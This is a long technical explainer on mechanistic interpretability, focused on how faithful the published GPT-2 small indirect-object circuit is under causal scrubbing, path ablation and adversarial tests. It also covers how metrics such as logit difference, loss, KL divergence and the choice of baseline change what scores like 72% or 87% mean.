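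*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *token induction heads*, which copy the next token, from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The paper tests for concept heads by transferring a head's output into another context. For example, a tokenizer may split "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". If the head copies only the next token, the transfer should make "card" more likely. If it copies the word's meaning, "inals" should become more likely too. This test identified concept heads in four open models.

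They then removed each kind of head from Llama-2-7B. As they removed more token heads, the model's ability to copy nonsense strings fell much faster than its performance on tasks involving meaning. Without the concept heads, the model could still copy nonsense but became much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy ordinary English words when only one kind of head was removed, presumably because the other kind was enough.

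With 32 token heads removed, the model often paraphrased a passage it would otherwise have repeated word for word, writing "times" instead of "cases", for example. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a repeated Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues conclude that literal copying and copying by meaning normally work in parallel. An explanation of induction in these models would therefore need to describe both, and the two-head account covers at most literal copying.

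## How much of indirect object identification does the published circuit explain?

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together achieve 87% of the model's performance at picking the indirect object. Alexandre Variengien, a coauthor, later tested the same circuit with causal scrubbing. It scored 50%, and 22% when only direct connections between heads were allowed.

### The task and the heads

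In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and with either name first. They measured the logit difference between the two names, so the circuit is meant to explain why the model ranks Mary above John, not why it predicts a name at all. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56. The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of them, although its average probability was only 49%.

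The 26 heads fall into seven classes. As before, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
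| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Keep the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
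| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The researchers worked backwards from the logits using a technique they called *path patching*. They ran the model on a normal sentence but, along one chosen route, replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered. They found the name movers by testing routes straight to the logits, then found the S-inhibition heads by testing routes to the name movers' queries, and continued back to the earliest layers.

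They then tested what the heads do. The name movers gave the indirect object 59% of their attention on average. The researchers also calculated what a head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the subject's name, its position, or both. To find out, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly fit a simple formula:

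logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if its signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other person. The name variable is 0 if the signal contains an unrelated name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. When the name was right but the position was wrong, the logit difference was −0.99, so the model preferred John. The short algorithm removes a repeated name, whereas the model mostly avoids the place where that name first appeared.

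The induction heads help supply this position signal. In the standard account of induction, a head that attends to "went" would copy "went" to the output. In this circuit, its output instead acts as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues didn't work out how.

The researchers found the backup heads by accident. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers kept the eight backup heads with the largest effect after the removal, although only four behave much like ordinary name movers. They guessed that training with dropout had made the model robust to missing parts, and that negative name movers help it hedge, which would lower its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and gave a more general account, in which the head lowers the logits of words that the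 model would otherwise copy from the context.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F(C) the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally. C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
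- *Minimality*: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of its other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

On faithfulness, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which gives the figure of 87%.

Completeness is meant to detect backup mechanisms that are missing from the circuit. Suppose a model has two mechanisms for a task and either is enough, but the circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, only the model can still do the task.

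A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers couldn't test them all. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then searched for worse cases by adding heads to the removed set one at a time, choosing each to widen the gap. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because such sets mix several classes, the researchers could learn little from them about what the circuit lacks.

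Minimality is easier to satisfy. Removing duplicate-token head 0.1 after the other two heads in its class lowered the logit difference by 1.30. For two of the backup heads, the largest change the researchers found was 0.04, about 1% of the original logit difference. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, but the head still counts as necessary because the formula ignores the direction of the change.

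The researchers also tried a simpler circuit with half as many heads (13), leaving out the backups and negative name movers. It matched the model at least as well as the full circuit did, scoring 0.1 on faithfulness, where lower is better. A score of 87% is therefore weak evidence that the list of heads is complete. The simpler circuit was less complete under random removals, but the targeted search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

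The score also covers only the attention heads. All the MLPs kept working, and the researchers didn't investigate what they contribute. Without any MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The test shows that 26 heads, each at its assigned position, are nearly enough if the MLPs can process their outputs in any way.

### An average that gave away the answer

Mean ablation requires a choice of sentences to average over, and the researchers' first choice hid part of the circuit. They averaged each head's output over sentences from the task itself, all of which contain one name twice. The average output of a duplicate-token head therefore still indicated that a name was repeated, though not which one. So ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to do little harm, even though the proposed algorithm depends on them.

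The researchers instead averaged over sentences with three different names, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and Alice gives someone a drink, so the average doesn't signal that a name was repeated. They averaged within each template so that the replacement still fits the sentence's grammar.

### Nodes against paths

Variengien ran causal scrubbing on 100 sentences. Heads and routes outside the circuit received activations from sentences with the same template but random names. In the first experiment, every MLP worked normally on the circuit's routes, as in the original tests. The average logit difference was 1.854, or 50% of the intact model's, with a standard deviation of 2.127 across sentences.

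One of the two reasons Variengien gave for the drop from 87% is that resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. An output from another sentence can contain the wrong name, while an average output contains no particular name. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods on the same 26 heads and found a faithfulness of 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resampling. They set zero at the score of an empty circuit and used different sentences, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Variengien's. But the 31-point fall suggests that resampling could account for much of his 37-point drop.

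The other reason is that causal scrubbing preserves only the routes in the hypothesis, whereas the original test preserved whole heads. An induction head adds its output to the residual stream at the second "John". In the proposed circuit, the S-inhibition heads read it there and influence the name movers. But the name movers can also attend to the second "John" and read the same output directly:

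```
induction head ───> S-inhibition head ───> name mover ───> logits
      │                                        ^
      └────────── not in the circuit ──────────┘
```

All three heads in the diagram belong to the circuit, so a test that ablates nodes leaves them all working, and the signal can travel along both routes. Causal scrubbing gives the name mover a separate copy of the induction head for the lower route and runs that copy on another sentence, so only the upper route still carries the right signal.

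Suppose the upper route adds 2 to the logit difference and the lower route adds 1. The node test includes both routes and gives 3, the same as the full model, so the circuit scores 100%. The path test gives 2, or 67%, because it excludes the lower route, which uses a connection that is not in the proposed circuit.

But a stricter test doesn't always give a lower score. If the lower route subtracts 1 instead, the full model and the node test both give 1, while the path test still gives 2, a score of 200%. Something similar may have happened when *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* mean-ablated every edge outside this circuit rather than every node. The median score was well over 100%, apparently because the circuit leaves out connections that work against the right answer.

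### From 50% to 22%

Variengien's second experiment preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, without MLPs in between. The hypothesis doesn't explain every input to these heads, so the experiment left some inputs unrestricted. For example, anything could still influence the S-inhibition heads' queries, and the name movers could still receive the names after the first MLP had processed them. The logit difference fell to 0.831, or 22% of the original. More than half of the logit difference that survived the first experiment therefore depended on MLPs missing from the circuit diagram.

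The scrubbed model's results varied widely between sentences in both experiments, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 sentences, each average is uncertain by about six points, so the difference between 50% and 22% is probably not chance. If the logit differences in the first experiment followed a normal distribution, John would have had the higher logit in about a fifth of the sentences. Variengien didn't know why the results varied so much, but suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms.

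He still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of routes for describing how GPT-2 small achieves a high logit difference. But many other routes matter, and he knew of no concise way to describe them. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought based on the faithfulness score, though not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

Lawrence Chan, who co-developed causal scrubbing, took the result as evidence that the circuit was importantly incomplete and that ablating nodes is a limited test. He noted that the researchers couldn't have used causal scrubbing, the better test, because their work had helped to inspire it. Chan also thought the circuit was probably fitted too closely to the average logit difference. The circuit matches the model poorly if one compares them on each sentence and averages the absolute differences.

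### The wrong answers

The original 87% figure, like a scrubbed loss, compares only averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the circuit's score varied widely from sentence to sentence. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the circuit's output with the model's on a million pairs of normal and replacement inputs, and found that the circuit's worst results were far worse than its average.

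Zhang and colleagues looked at the 884 sentences out of 100,000 that GPT-2 small gets wrong. For each one, they checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the model.

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

With mean ablation, the circuit usually gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one, so it describes a more reliable way of doing the task than the model's own. With resampling, the circuit reproduces more of the model's errors but also fails on more of the sentences that the model gets right. Circuits found by software for the same task reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors under mean ablation, even though the software was designed to find circuits that match the model's whole output distribution.

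The errors that the published circuit failed to reproduce had identifiable causes. Zhang and colleagues added 63 more combinations of head and position to the circuit, then tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75% of these errors, up from 14%, while its agreement with the model on the other sentences fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced only 17–41% of the errors.

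Many of these errors depended on the object being given. In sentences ending "gave a bone to", for instance, the researchers replaced what the restored heads read from "bone" with what they would read from "snack". This kind of change restored the right name in 107 of 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. In 68 of those 107, the correction disappeared when the researchers kept the S-inhibition heads' outputs as they were before the change. The object therefore affects how strongly the model avoids the subject's name, a connection that the three-step algorithm leaves out. Wang's team had suspected something like this in 2022, since a dog is also a plausible recipient of a bone.

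### Sentences with two repeated names

If GPT-2 small simply removes repeated names, it should make more mistakes when Mary is also mentioned twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a line such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her something. The model then ranked John above Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. This supports the idea that repetition matters, but the model still got more than three quarters of the sentences that repeated Mary right, which removing repeated names can't explain.

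Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such sentences. They generated 200 of each kind:

| Mentions of Mary before the answer | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

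The circuit did better than the full model when both names were repeated, although it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", so the ablation disables them at the second "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads receive a clear signal about John but none about Mary. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mainly to John.

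The researchers' labels for the positions give the circuit the answer, because identifying which repeated name is "the second mention of the subject" requires already knowing who is giving the drink. This didn't inflate the score on the original sentences, where only one name is repeated, but it means a high score on the new sentences isn't evidence for the algorithm.

The list of heads generalised better. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for the longer sentences and found all the original heads again, with extra connections from the added words. The new circuits shared 92% of their edges with the original when Mary appeared twice, and 85% when she appeared three times.

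### What the heads pass to each other

Several later experiments tested the claims about what information the heads pass on. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each head's activation with only three facts about the sentence: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which comes first. They calculated a vector for each possible value of each fact, then approximated the activation as

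average activation + vector for the indirect object + vector for the subject + vector for the order

For example, to get the vector for "Mary" as the indirect object, they averaged the activation over all sentences in which "Mary" has that role and subtracted the overall average. They replaced the outputs or inputs of whole groups of heads with these approximations, and found the approximations both sufficient and necessary for the task. Approximations based on a richer set of facts did no better. This is good evidence that Wang and colleagues identified the right variables, at least for the original kind of sentence.

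The model's use of name order is less simple. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence by finding which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, these circuits formed two distinct groups, depending on which name came first. The groups shared many signals, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones in each.

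When the indirect object is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the mark doesn't help, and head 9.9 uses more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive. But they imply that an average over both orders mixes two ways of finding the indirect object that share most of their heads.

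### Beyond GPT-2 small

The circuit's parts seem to help with other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined a task about the colours of objects and found largely the same induction and mover heads at work. The inhibition heads were also active, but their signal was too noisy to help. Making them behave more as they do in indirect object identification raised accuracy dramatically. This result supports the claim about what inhibition heads do, because the claim correctly predicts the effect of changing them.

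Other models solve the original task somewhat differently. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of them attend to the two names. In Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found that the circuits varied mainly with the wording of the sentence, not with the order of the names.

Pythia's developers also released copies of the models from many stages of training, which show that copying and suppression develop at different times. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that early in training the models usually predicted the repeated name over the right one. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model predicted the right name only 32% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

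At this stage, some heads already copied the repeated name to the output. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name these heads read at the first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so they were copying the name they read. The head that later suppresses the repeated name still gave that name less than 1% of its attention.

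Dahiya and Blondin then copied that head's final parameters into the early model. In models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, this one change produced 35–68% of the improvement in logit difference that the rest of training would bring.

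## Does it matter whether one measures the logit difference or the full next-token loss?

The scores for the indirect object circuit are fractions of a logit difference, while Redwood's scores for parentheses and induction are based on the loss. The choice matters because a circuit can match the model perfectly on one measure and fail badly on the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that, on the sentence about Mary and John, a model gives Mary a logit of 10 and John a logit of 6.5, and that the tens of thousands of other tokens together add as much to the softmax denominator as one token with a logit of 10. These numbers are invented, but they give Mary a probability of 49%, the same as GPT-2 small's average. Circuit A lowers both names' logits by 6. Circuit B raises John's logit to 9 and changes nothing else.

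| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's logit | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| John's logit | 6.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| All other tokens together | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Probability of Mary | 49% | 0.25% | 42% |
| Loss if Mary comes next | 0.71 | 6.00 | 0.86 |

Circuit A reproduces the model's logit difference exactly but would almost never output "Mary". Circuit B keeps less than a third of the logit difference, yet its loss is only 0.15 nats higher than the model's.

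To predict "Mary", a model has to expect one of the two names and then pick the right one. The loss splits into a part for each. If d is the logit difference, then

loss = −ln P(Mary or John) + ln(1 + e^(−d))

The full model's loss is 0.68 + 0.03, circuit A's is 5.97 + 0.03, and circuit B's is 0.55 + 0.31. The logit difference determines only the second term, which makes up about 4% of the full model's loss.

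The two measures can also diverge in a real model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence with another mention of John, GPT-2 small's average logit difference hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the average probability of "Mary" rose from 49% to 59%. The model already gave Mary a much higher probability than John, so most of that rise probably came from an increase in the combined probability of the two names.

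The main argument for the logit difference is that it isolates the choice between the names. A circuit scored on the loss would also have to include whatever makes the model predict a name after "gave a drink to", which is a different ability and probably involves different components. The logit difference is also easier to trace, because the components' contributions to it add up, apart from the final rescaling step. The loss can't be split into a sum this way, because softmax combines all the logits.

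The logit difference can keep growing when the behaviour has almost stopped changing. In indirect object identification, raising it from 3 to 10 increases the correct name's share of the two names' combined probability only from 95% to nearly 100%. The logit difference also requires a specific wrong answer. Indirect object identification has an obvious one, but ordinary text usually doesn't, which is one reason to use the loss for induction. The loss is also what training minimised, and it depends on the actual probability the model gives to the next token.

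### What the circuit was supposed to explain

The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper said that the sentence "should be completed with" Mary. Lawrence Chan, who helped the team respond to reviewers, later recalled that a reviewer for the machine learning conference ICLR had objected to this definition. The research was about why Mary gets a higher logit than John, not why Mary's logit is high. Chan said the team clarified this only near the end of the review process.

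That first version reported both the logit difference and the probability of the right name for the full model, but its main tests scored the circuit only on the average logit difference. The 87% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the circuit would output "Mary". Even a high probability of "Mary" couldn't be credited entirely to the circuit, because all the MLPs kept working and the averages that replaced the other heads came from sentences with the same grammar, so they could still indicate that the next word should be a name.

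*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* includes a real case that resembles circuit A. The researchers tested the circuit on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". For everything outside the circuit, they used activations from a sentence in which Samuel and Gregory go to the house and William gives a snack. These were the three highest logits:

| | First | Second | Third |
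|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Tiffany, 19.60 | the, 14.24 | Sean, 13.91 |
| Circuit | them, 16.64 | the, 16.31 | Tiffany, 14.82 |

The circuit still ranked Tiffany above Sean, who wasn't among its top three predictions, so it chose correctly between the names. But its top prediction was "them". That word fits naturally in the replacement sentence, where William could be giving the snack to Samuel and Gregory, so the rest of the model was presumably still predicting the end of that sentence.

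### Averages and individual inputs

Researchers also have to decide whether to compare averages or individual predictions. Here are invented logit differences for four sentences:

| Sentence | Model | Circuit | Circuit minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The averages match exactly, even though the circuit is wrong on every sentence and the model's hardest case is the circuit's easiest. The average absolute error is 2, and the largest is 3. Averaging the loss can hide errors in the same way. The ICLR reviewer also raised the problem of using average differences instead of average absolute differences.

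Absolute differences still cover only two tokens. To compare all of the model's predictions, researchers often use the *KL divergence*. If the model gives token t a probability of p_t and the circuit gives it q_t, the divergence is

Σ_t p_t · ln(p_t / q_t)

The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's is the average extra loss the circuit would have if the next token were drawn at random from the model's predictions. It is 2.34 nats for circuit A and 0.12 for circuit B, assuming the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. It is never negative, so errors on different inputs can't cancel out, and it is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical.

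The choice of metric matters for software that searches for circuits. Conmy and colleagues found that their search performed worse with the logit difference than with the KL divergence. A search that optimizes only for a high logit difference will tend to discard components that lower it, such as the negative name movers, even though they are part of how the model works.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should match every prediction. Redwood favoured average loss, arguing that some of the variation between inputs is noise, such as interference between features that share neurons. Someone who wants to know why a model does well, and whether it will do well on new data, may not need to explain these fluctuations. The KL divergence would penalise an explanation for each one it failed to reproduce.

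The argument is weaker if the aim is to understand the model's mistakes. Chan thought the average logit difference was the right measure for indirect object identification and many other purposes, but acknowledged that explaining only the successes is not enough for studying failures. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the task's sentences wrong, so an average can hide those failures almost completely.

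Apparent noise may also have a cause. Zhang and colleagues, who reported both kinds of measure for the indirect object circuit, traced many of the errors the circuit missed to the object being given. Dismissing those errors as noise would have meant missing a real part of the mechanism.

### The worst inputs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from their models. These were the indirect object circuit, the circuit for years greater than a given year, and a circuit in a small attention-only model for naming a function's next parameter in Python documentation. For each task, the researchers sampled a million pairs of an ordinary input and a replacement input. They used the replacement input for everything outside the circuit, then calculated the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

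One version of the test paired inputs as the original datasets did. In the indirect-object task, for example, the two sentences had the same place and object but different names.

| Task | Average KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The indirect object circuit's maximum is about 15 times its average. One of its worst failures was on a sentence in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace. The model favoured "Stephen", with a logit of 17.77. The circuit favoured "Jacob", the giver, with a logit of 20.96, more than 6 above any other token. The logit difference for this sentence would show the mistake, but a few such sentences have little effect on an average.

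The greater-year circuit was much more reliable, and even its worst predictions were valid answers. But those predictions show another difference from the model that a task-specific score can miss. For a sentence about sanctions that began in 1520, the model's top three endings were 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are correct because they are later than 20, but the circuit had lost the model's apparent preference for round numbers.

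In the main version of the test, any input could be paired with any replacement. The researchers argued that this was fair because the proposed indirect object algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. The average divergence for that circuit rose from 0.59 to 5.15, and the maximum from 8.83 to 14.64. These larger figures are hard to reconcile with the logits published alongside them. In one of the ten worst pairs, with a divergence of 13.35, the circuit and the model both gave "Erica" the highest logit, which would normally mean a much smaller divergence. The figures from the matched pairs are more reliable.

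The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, though sentences about a basketball were also among the ten worst. The dataset contained only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

A search like this can find bad cases but can't rule out worse ones. The researchers proved how many random inputs are enough to bound a percentile. With 1,049 inputs, for example, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This bounds how badly the circuit does on 99% of inputs from the same distribution, but not on the remaining 1% or on other kinds of sentences.

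### From selected tokens to ordinary text

The logit difference restricts which outputs count. Researchers can also restrict which inputs count, as Redwood did with induction. Its scores of 35% to 91% cover only predictions after tokens for which induction is especially useful. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood notes that this amounts to making no claim about the model's behaviour after other tokens. Redwood also reports that running the same experiments on all tokens lowered the scores, but doesn't say by how much.

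This is probably because the two heads do other things elsewhere in the text, as Redwood also suspected, so an account of induction would explain a smaller share of their total effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' later score of 28% covered every token, but it may be lower than 35% partly because they counted errors more strictly.

*Copy Suppression* tried to explain a single head on ordinary web text from the start. This was head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. The researchers proposed that it works in three steps:

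1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept what the head copied from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that directly lowered the logit of the token the head was attending to. They then compared the damage with the damage from replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average:

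effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept / KL divergence with the whole contribution replaced)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head copied from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it wrote gave 81.1%. The researchers also calculated the score in two other ways, using the loss:

| Measure of damage | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | 76.9% |
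| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |

The last two scores differ so much because the head makes the model's prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. If the simplified head helps too little on one token and harms too little on another, the two errors cancel in the average change but add up in the absolute change. The account therefore explains most of the head's net benefit but less than half of its effect on individual losses. It did better in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the loss most, scoring 73.3% on the absolute measure.

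The KL divergence and the loss also weight unlikely words differently. Suppose a head raises the probability of the actual next word from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The loss falls by 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00004, because the model's overall predictions have barely changed. The researchers found that cases with a small divergence and a large change in loss were more common than the reverse, and thought this partly explained the lower score.

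The 76.9% should also be compared with results for other heads. When the researchers applied the same restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers, the restrictions on their own often preserved more than half of a head's effect. Head 10.7 still scored highest on the full test, but some of its score probably reflects how much the test leaves intact. The test uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, and the researchers say they don't explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it is.

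They also tried a stricter test of where the head attends. They left what the head copies alone but recalculated its attention using only the identity of each earlier token and how strongly the model was predicting it. This preserved just 25% of the effect. The score rose to 61% when they also let the head respond to related words, such as "pier" and "Pier", and fitted two parameters for every token in the vocabulary.

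## What does a figure such as 72% or 87% mean?

In all these percentages, 100% is the intact model's performance, but the meaning of 0% varies. For the parenthesis classifier, 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. For induction, it is the loss when the outputs of two heads are replaced. For the indirect object circuit, it is a logit difference of zero, or no preference between the two names. Changing the zero point can turn a high score into a low one even if the model and the explanation stay the same.

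### Worse than a constant guess

The parenthesis experiment that combined all the detailed claims had a loss of 1.22. It scored 72% because shuffling the labels gives a loss of 4.30. But one can do much better than 4.30 without a network. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, one could ignore the string and always give "balanced" a probability of 26%. The loss of this constant guess is

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

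Here are some of the experiments rescored with the constant guess as 0%:

| Experiment | Loss | Score with shuffled labels as 0% | Score with a constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 1a | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| 2b | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 3b | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The hypotheses rank in the same order on both scales, but the gaps between their scores differ a lot. Correcting the count test, the change from 1a to 1b, raised the score by five points on Redwood's scale and 39 on the other.

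One of Redwood's researchers acknowledged in a later comment that the final result was worse than a constant model, or "a rock", and that the original post should probably have mentioned this. The researcher still thought the explanation was meaningful, because the model is very confident and scrubbing largely preserves that confidence. When a confident model is wrong, its loss is high. With shuffled labels, the model is wrong on 39% of the strings, so a loss of 4.30 is about 11 nats per mistake, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about one in 60,000. The researcher expected the scrubbed model to easily beat the constant model if one first rescaled its outputs with a linear formula fitted to minimise the loss.

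The published accuracy partly supports this defence. The scrubbed model is right on 82% of the strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%, so the model does retain information about the answer. A crude correction recovers only a modest amount of it. If we kept the scrubbed model's answers but gave each one a probability of 82%, the loss would be 0.47, which scores 18% against the constant guess.

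Another commenter had no objection to scores for models that do worse than a constant guess, but thought others shouldn't be expected to care about them without very extensive justification. The choice of baseline depends partly on what the explanation is for. Redwood wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, including its confident ones, and a constant guess explains none of them. The constant guess is the more informative comparison for someone who wants to know how much of the model's skill the explanation captures.

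### Why 35% and 72% can't be compared

On the scale used for the induction percentages, 0% and 100% differ by a loss of only 0.053 nats. If 0% were instead the loss of a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, the standard account would score 99.7% rather than 35%. Nearly everything the model has learned about language would then count as recovered, although the account doesn't cover most of it.

Redwood's narrower baseline is much more sensible for a claim about two heads, but it means that we can't tell which model Redwood understood better by comparing the 35% for induction with the 72% for parentheses. The experiments also combine inputs differently. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, each induction run used only one other passage for all its replacements, whereas a run on the parenthesis classifier could combine ten or more strings.

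The 87% for indirect objects looks more like a share, since it is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. But such ratios needn't lie between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M that scored 3.48, or 348%, on one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. A circuit in a Gemma model scored 0.07 on another kind. As the researchers added features to the circuits, the scores approached 1 slowly and sometimes moved away from it. If each feature added a fixed share of the behaviour, the scores would rise steadily and never pass 1.

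### Losing half a nat

Even a score above 90% can conceal a large loss of ability. Lawrence Chan gave the example of a language model with a loss of 2.1 nats, where random performance is 10. If an explanation recovers a loss of 2.6, its score is

(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) ≈ 93.7%

But a model 100 or 1,000 times smaller may also have a loss of 2.6. Language models reduce their loss quickly at first, by learning which words are common and which often occur together. Later improvements in ability reduce the loss much less. Every tenth of a nat counts equally in a percentage of loss recovered, so most of the percentage comes from what even a weak model can do.

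*Dmitry's Koan* makes the same point with an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from how often each token has followed the previous few. This model recovers most of the loss, but its loss is still higher than that of GPT-1 or even a much smaller transformer. A table of n-gram frequencies could therefore score highly as an "explanation" of a large language model without explaining any of the abilities that small models lack. The essay suggests that something like a logarithmic scale would measure quality better.

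Researchers who study sparse autoencoders face this problem when they replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation. Some prefer to measure the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. In Chan's example, if a model trained with a hundredth of the compute also had a loss of 2.6, the score would be 1% instead of 93.7%. This method requires a series of smaller models for comparison, but training them takes little compute relative to the large one.

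### Shlegeris's second thoughts

A few months after Redwood published causal scrubbing, Buck Shlegeris wrote that what he most regretted about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He gave the scores for induction and parentheses as "like 20% and 50%", apparently from memory, since the published scores are 35% for the standard account of induction and 72% for the full parenthesis hypothesis.

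Shlegeris said he didn't really know whether such numbers meant that the explanations were basically wrong, or mostly right but missing various minor factors. He would have been inclined to think an explanation that scored 95% was basically correct, although Chan's example shows that this also depends on the baseline. He thought researchers should treat explanations with lower scores as partly correct and work out how to measure partial correctness.

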